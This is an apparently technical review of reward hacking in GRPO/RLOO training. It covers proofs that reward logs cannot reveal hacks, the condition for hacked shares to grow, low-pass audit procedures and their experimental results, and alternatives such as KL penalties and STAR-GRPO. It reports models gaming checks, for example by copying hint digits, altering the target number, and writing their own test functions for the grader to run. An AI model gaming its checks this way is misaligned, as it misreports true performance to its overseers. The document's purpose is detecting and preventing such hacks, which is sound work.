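RLOO and GRPO compute their updates from proxy rewards, so drawing more answers per prompt gives more information about the proxy but not about true reward. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that the complete record of a training run can be the same whether many of the rewarded answers are hacks or none are. To find hacks, a developer has to apply a stricter check to some of the rewarded answers.

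### Why more rollouts don't reveal hacks

Moya and colleagues compare two cases in which an automatic check gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0 and accepts every correct answer. In one case, every accepted answer is correct, and in the other, some are wrong. Both cases use the same prompts, check, starting model and random seeds.

1. Both runs start from the same weights, so the model gives the same first answers.
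2. The reward depends only on the check, so the answers get the same rewards.
3. The same rewards produce the same update, so the model gives the same answers in the next round too.
4. Repeating the argument covers the whole run.

The two runs have the same rewards, gradients, KL divergences and answer lengths throughout, so an alarm based on any of these would go off in both runs or in neither. Sampling 64 answers per prompt instead of 4 makes the record longer, but it is still identical for the two runs.

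Even if we know that some accepted answers are hacks, we can't reliably identify them from the training record alone. If a method uses only that record to label accepted answers as correct or hacked, then for any accepted answer there is a possible case in which its label is wrong at least half the time. Moya and colleagues also prove that no such method is guaranteed to make hacks rarer without making correct answers rarer. The record would be the same if the hacks and correct answers were swapped, so an update that removes hacks in one case removes correct answers in the other.

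These theorems rule out guarantees, but inspection can still help, because a developer who reads the answers, or knows what a real solution must contain, has information that the rewards lack. A sudden change in length or format is a good reason to read some answers, although it doesn't show whether they have become worse.

Moya and colleagues also trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, with GRPO. The task was to replace each of six digits with a two-digit code, but the automatic check compared only the last two digits of the twelve-digit answer. Every prompt contained a hint with the right last two digits and at least one error before them, so copying the hint earned the reward. They first fine-tuned the model on a mixture of correct answers, copied hints and failures, then ran 20 rounds of GRPO with two prompts per round and G = 8.

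On test prompts, the share of answers that passed the check rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. These are averages over five seeds, and both changes occurred in every seed. A developer who saw only the rewards would have thought the run was almost perfect. The hint and the fine-tuning made this hack unusually easy to learn, so the size of the drop in correct answers is a poor guide to ordinary training.

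### When the hacked share grows

Let p be the share of answers that pass the check, and let q, the hacked share, be the fraction of passing answers that are hacks. The share of correct answers is then p(1 − q). If p rises from 50% to 60% while q rises from 20% to 40%, the share of correct answers falls from 40% to 36%.

Moya and colleagues derive the condition for q to grow under exact gradient ascent in very small steps. Let s_C, s_H and s_F be the directions in which to change the weights to make correct answers, hacks and failures more likely. The hacked share grows if and only if

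(s_H − s_C) · (s_C − s_F) + q · |s_H − s_C|² > 0

The first term is positive if favouring correct answers over failures also favours hacks over correct answers. It can also be negative, and then it works against the hack. The second term is never negative and grows with q, because hacks contribute more to the update when they make up more of the rewarded answers. Hacking can therefore reinforce itself, although the directions also change during training, which may stop the growth.

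In the simplest model, a prompt has one correct answer, one hack and one failure, and training adjusts a separate score for each. The condition is then that the hack is more common than the correct answer. The digit task fits this pattern, since the model began with 39.1% hacks and 30.5% correct answers. In a real language model, updates on one prompt also affect other prompts, so this comparison is less reliable.

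In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) studied this effect with a transformer small enough that they could compute the probability of every answer. They trained it on 64 single-digit multiplication problems, using a check that accepted the right answer and one wrong answer, the hack, for each problem. With GRPO and G = 8, hacks started at about 13% of accepted answers, averaged over problems. This share fell by 10 percentage points when the accepted wrong answer was different for each problem, and rose by 66 points when it was the same for all of them. When a wrong answer is rejected on one prompt, training lowers its probability on other prompts too, so hacks that work on many prompts are more dangerous than those that work on only a few.

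### A checking procedure

1. Choose a stricter check that doesn't share the known weaknesses of the training check, such as a full test suite for code.
2. Apply it to a few hundred rewarded answers from the starting model to measure the initial hacked share.
3. Every ten updates or so, pick rewarded answers at random and apply the stricter check. If 300 answers include no hack, the hacked share is below 1% with 95% confidence.
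4. Multiply the hacked share by the pass rate to get the hack rate among all answers. If the pass rate rises from 20% to 60% and the hacked share falls from 30% to 20%, the hack rate doubles from 6% to 12%.
5. For each checked answer, record k, the number of answers in its group that passed the training check. Report the hacked share separately for low, middle and high values of k.
6. Record attempts to hack as well as successful hacks.
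7. If the hack rate is rising, repair the training check or start penalizing the hacks that the stricter check finds. Keep taking the random sample to see whether this works.

GRPO gives the largest advantages to hacks in groups with few passes (low k), so these need attention first. If most hacks are in groups with many passes (high k), the hack is already common on many prompts. In coding experiments by Li and colleagues, where hacking continued to spread, the share of hacks that came from groups with at least 12 passes out of 16 rose from about half to over 80%.

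The random sample needs to be separate from any checks aimed at low-pass groups. In the first five updates of the same experiments, 55% to 63% of the answers checked in low-pass groups were hacks, compared with 44% to 46% in randomly ordered groups, so the low-pass figure would have been too high as an estimate of the overall hacked share.

Attempted hacks matter because a model can try to hack and also solve the problem. In one hack in these experiments, the model wrote its own test function, which the grader then ran. After training with random checks, the models did this in 98.6% of answers to the easiest third of held-out problems, but only 1.9% counted as hacks because most of the solutions also passed the real tests. On the hardest third, 31.8% did, so a test set of only easy problems would have missed most of these hacks.

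When several hacks need repair, the ones that work across many prompts should come first. Li, Pandey and Chen compared two repairs that removed the same number of accepted errors. One removed a wrong answer accepted on every prompt, and the other removed wrong answers each accepted on a single prompt. Accuracy was 8 points higher with the first repair than with the second at one learning rate, and 38 points higher at a larger one. The average proxy reward was at least 0.973 in all conditions, so it would not have shown which repair was better.

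### Checking low-pass groups first

*Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li et al., October 2026) tests how to use a limited number of stricter checks, or audits, during GRPO training. In the LeetCode environment, Qwen3-4B solved programming problems, with 16 prompts per update and G = 16. In Countdown-Code, Qwen2.5-3B wrote arithmetic expressions to reach a target number, with 32 prompts per update and G = 8. The main hack in Countdown-Code was to replace the target with a number that the model's expression produced.

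Li and colleagues started from models that already hacked in about a quarter of their answers and trained them for 40 more steps. At each step, their method sorts the groups by how many answers passed the training check, from fewest to most. It then audits every passing answer in one group after another until it has checked a fixed share of the batch's passing answers, which was 33% in LeetCode and 28% in Countdown-Code.

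Suppose that the k passing answers in each group of G are either all hacks or all correct, and that both cases are equally likely at every k. The value of an audit is then proportional to √((G − k)/k), as is the advantage of a passing answer. With G = 16, one audit in a group with a single pass reduces the total advantage of hacks as much as 15 audits in a group with 15 passes. Real groups also mix hacks with correct answers, but on the frozen batches that Li and colleagues analysed, auditing the groups with the fewest passes first was optimal or very nearly optimal among methods that select whole groups by k alone.

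#### Working through one group

In Countdown-Code, a passing answer gets 1.2, and a well-formed failure gets 0.2. Suppose a group of eight contains two hacks and six failures.

1. Before an audit, the mean reward is (2 × 1.2 + 6 × 0.2)/8 = 0.45. The standard deviation is 0.463, so each hack has an advantage of (1.2 − 0.45)/0.463 = +1.62, and each failure has −0.54.
2. If the audit gives both hacks the ordinary failure reward of 0.2, all eight rewards are equal. Every advantage is zero, so the group no longer reinforces the hack but doesn't discourage it either.
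3. If the audit gives both hacks −0.8, the mean is −0.05 and the standard deviation is still 0.463. Each hack now has an advantage of −1.62, and each failure has +0.54. The update is exactly reversed.

The penalty of −0.8 is as far below the failure reward as the hack's original reward was above it. Giving the hack 0.7 instead would halve its lead over a failure, but this would have no effect on GRPO here, because dividing by the standard deviation would restore the hack's advantage of +1.62.

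A correct answer in the group changes the result. The table shows a second group, with two hacks, two correct answers and four failures.

| Reward for a caught hack | Hacks, first group | Hacks, second group | Correct answers, second group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 (no audit) | +1.62 | +0.94 | +0.94 |
| 0.2 (ordinary failure) | 0 | −0.54 | +1.62 |
| −0.8 (penalty) | −1.62 | −1.32 | +1.32 |

Giving a hack the same reward as an ordinary failure makes the hack less likely when the model can also solve the problem honestly. On problems the model can't solve, the hack becomes less likely only if its reward is lower than that of an ordinary failure.

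This also explains why random audits can fail. If a developer audits a random third of the groups like the first one, each audited group pushes away from the hack as strongly as each unaudited group pushes toward it. On average, a third of the original push toward the hack remains. Random audits would have to cover more than half of these groups to reverse the average update.

#### Results

The table gives the hack rate over the last ten training steps. All audits shown used the penalty. The LeetCode ranges cover three seeds, except for the result without audits, which comes from a single run. The Countdown-Code figures come from one seed.

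| Environment | Answers audited | Hack rate | Audits used | Held-out accuracy compared with low-pass audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeetCode | low-pass groups first | 0–0.2% | 1,314–1,385 | – |
| LeetCode | groups in random order | 36–52% | 2,451–2,714 | no detectable difference |
| LeetCode | none | 53% | 0 | not reported |
| Countdown-Code | low-pass groups first | 0.1% | 1,403 | – |
| Countdown-Code | groups in random order | 50% | 2,368 | 5.3 points lower |
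| Countdown-Code | every passing answer | 0.1% | 5,089 | 2.1 points higher |

On held-out LeetCode problems, the hack rate was at most 0.3% after low-pass audits and 49% to 62% after audits in random order. Low-pass audits also used about half as many checks, because the budget was a share of passing answers and so the number of checks fell as hacks disappeared.

In Countdown-Code, low-pass audits used 28% as many checks as a full audit. The full audit led by 2.1 points in held-out accuracy with one seed, but the methods tied with a second seed and low-pass audits led by 2.2 points with a third.

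The penalty mattered as much as the choice of groups. In single LeetCode runs that audited the eight lowest-pass groups at each step, the late hack rate was 46% with the ordinary failure reward and 0.04% with the penalty. Even when every passing answer was audited, the rate ranged from 1.4% to 21% across three seeds with the ordinary failure reward, but was zero in all three with the penalty.

Auditing too few answers can fail to prevent reward hacking even with the right penalty. When Li and colleagues audited only 10% of passing LeetCode answers, the low-pass method still had hack rates of 40% and 45% late in training in two seeds. When they audited 20%, the rates were below 0.3%. A much heavier penalty at the 10% budget suppressed hacking for about 15 steps before it returned. To estimate whether the budget is large enough, a developer can run a trial audit on a large batch, then sum the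 advantages of the known hacks. If the sum is positive, training is still likely to reinforce hacking.

Another approach is to audit individual answers at random and enlarge the penalty to compensate for unchecked hacks. In Countdown-Code, a caught hack received −5.94 instead of −0.8. This suppressed hacking when GRPO did not divide by the standard deviation, but held-out accuracy was 6.1 to 11.8 points lower than with low-pass audits. When GRPO did divide by it, the hack rate late in training was 19%. The large penalty lowers the group's mean reward, so an uncaught hack in the same group can still get a positive advantage.

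Moya and colleagues used random audits more successfully in their digit task. Their method estimates the direction that makes hacks more likely, removes the part of it that would change the pass rate, and subtracts the rest from each update. Auditing a quarter of accepted answers, or about 72 per run, led to 95.2% correctness, compared with 2.2% under ordinary GRPO. But when Li and colleagues adapted the method to Countdown-Code, the late hack rate rose to 65%. They had to change the method because the original version made the model collapse within one step, so this isn't a direct replication. Still, the result suggests that success on a small artificial task may not carry over to larger models and full fine-tuning.

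### Other responses to hacking

| Response | Evidence in group-based training | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller G | theory only | slows the growth of hacks but doesn't reverse it |
| No division by the standard deviation | tested mainly alongside audits | hacks still have positive advantages |
| Reliability-weighted advantages | tested in two settings | both scores may contain the same error |
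| KL penalty | tested, with mixed results | also holds back correct answers |
| Early stopping | inferred from curves of true reward | requires true reward to find the peak |

#### Changing G or the normalization

Reducing the group size G doesn't change RLOO's average push toward a hack, and in GRPO it has less effect once the hack is common. If a quarter of answers are hacks and no other answers earn a reward, reducing G from 16 to 4 lowers GRPO's average push from 0.40 to 0.27. The push is still positive, so hacking continues to grow.

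Li and colleagues also tried low-pass audits in Countdown-Code without dividing by the standard deviation. Late in training, hack rates stayed at or below 0.12% in three seeds, and correctness was 4 to 11 points higher than with the division. But the answers were longer, and generation used 18% to 30% more tokens. The comparison doesn't show that removing the division would stop hacking without audits. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) used GRPO without the division and still saw a model exploit a language-model judge.

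Normalizing each part of the reward separately, as MO-GRPO does, can't detect an answer that fools all the scores.

#### Reliability-weighted advantages

*STAR-GRPO* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses two scores for each answer. If the training score is unusually high compared with the second score, the answer gets a reliability weight below 1. STAR-GRPO uses these weights both to estimate the group's baseline and to compute the advantages.

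The first use matters because a false high score also lowers the advantages of the other answers. Suppose seven answers score 0, and an eighth, suspicious answer scores high but has a reliability of 0.1. Multiplying ordinary GRPO advantages by the weights shrinks the suspicious answer's advantage from 2.65 to 0.26 but leaves the other seven at −0.38. STAR-GRPO limits the suspicious answer's advantage to 0.1 and the others' to about 0.014 in size. STAR-GRPO therefore weakens a suspected hack's influence but, unlike the audit penalty, doesn't make the hack's advantage negative.

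In a test on medical tasks with a group size of 16, Tian and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on scores from a language model that followed a marking rubric. A second language model scored the answers without the rubric, and a third judged the results. The third model gave an average score of 0.317 after STAR-GRPO and 0.271 after ordinary GRPO, although STAR-GRPO had a slightly lower training score (0.549 compared with 0.564). These results are consistent with STAR-GRPO reducing reward hacking.

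Their other test, with G = 8, is harder to interpret. A mismatch between two models' token vocabularies let the trained model earn undeservedly high scores. Ordinary GRPO optimized the faulty score, while STAR-GRPO optimized a corrected one, so the improvement can't be credited to the reliability weights alone. Tian and colleagues also prove that if an error raises both scores equally, the difference between the scores can't reveal it.

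#### KL penalties

A KL penalty didn't measurably improve the gold reward in the PPO experiments by Gao and colleagues. In theory, it should also help little when hacks and correct answers earn the same reward, because exponential tilting multiplies their probabilities by the same factor and preserves the ratio between them. If the reference model gives correct answers 8% of the time and hacks 2% of the time, hacks make up a fifth of accepted answers at every penalty strength. A penalty strong enough to keep the hack rate near 2% also keeps the rate of correct answers near 8%.

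The multiplication experiment shows that this can do harm. When each problem accepted a different wrong answer, training without a penalty made the hacks less common. Adding a strong penalty (β = 0.3) removed this benefit and lowered accuracy from 98% to 82%. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) also tested larger values of β, using GRPO without the standard deviation on summarization, and found that they kept the model closer to the reference but limited exploration.

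Ackermann and colleagues propose replacing the KL penalty with a penalty on the size of the gradient, on the theory that hacks often lie at sharp peaks of the proxy reward. The gradient penalty did better than a KL penalty in their tests with reward models, mathematics checks and language-model judges, but it didn't stop hacks from increasing in a simulation by Moya and colleagues. Both results are plausible, because the penalty can steer training away from sharp peaks but not from a broad region of wrong answers that score highly.

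#### Early stopping

Whether early stopping helps depends on how common hacks are at the start. Moya and colleagues simulated training on eight prompts with a fixed set of possible answers. Answers that passed the check started with two-thirds of the total probability. When hacks were initially 10% of the passing answers, correctness rose throughout training. At 30%, it rose and then fell, so stopping at the peak would have helped. At 50%, it fell from the beginning, and any training made the model worse. Proxy reward rose in all three cases, so the developer would need the stricter check to tell them apart.

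### How reliable the stricter check must be

A stricter check can do harm if it often rejects correct answers. Suppose 2% of passing answers are hacks, and the check catches every hack but also fails 5% of correct answers. Then about 71% of the answers it flags are correct, and penalizing them would discourage legitimate solutions. Before using the check to set rewards, a developer should have people review a sample of flagged answers.

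Once the stricter check's verdicts affect the rewards, it becomes part of the proxy, and training can favour hacks that pass both checks. The argument about identical training records then applies to the two checks together. Li and colleagues assumed that their stricter check was reliable, and it took few resources to run, so they didn't test the harder case in which the stricter check is flawed or needs many resources.

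Many writing and advice tasks have no exact check. For these tasks, *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to read training answers periodically and write penalties for bad habits that the reward model seems to encourage. A judge then applies the penalties to every answer. In clinical counselling and creative writing, when training used the reward model alone, its score kept rising but results on external benchmarks eventually fell. With the penalties, training could continue for longer and produced better results. The language model can still miss a bad habit, so the developer should keep some human-reviewed answers out of the reward calculation and use them only to measure true reward.
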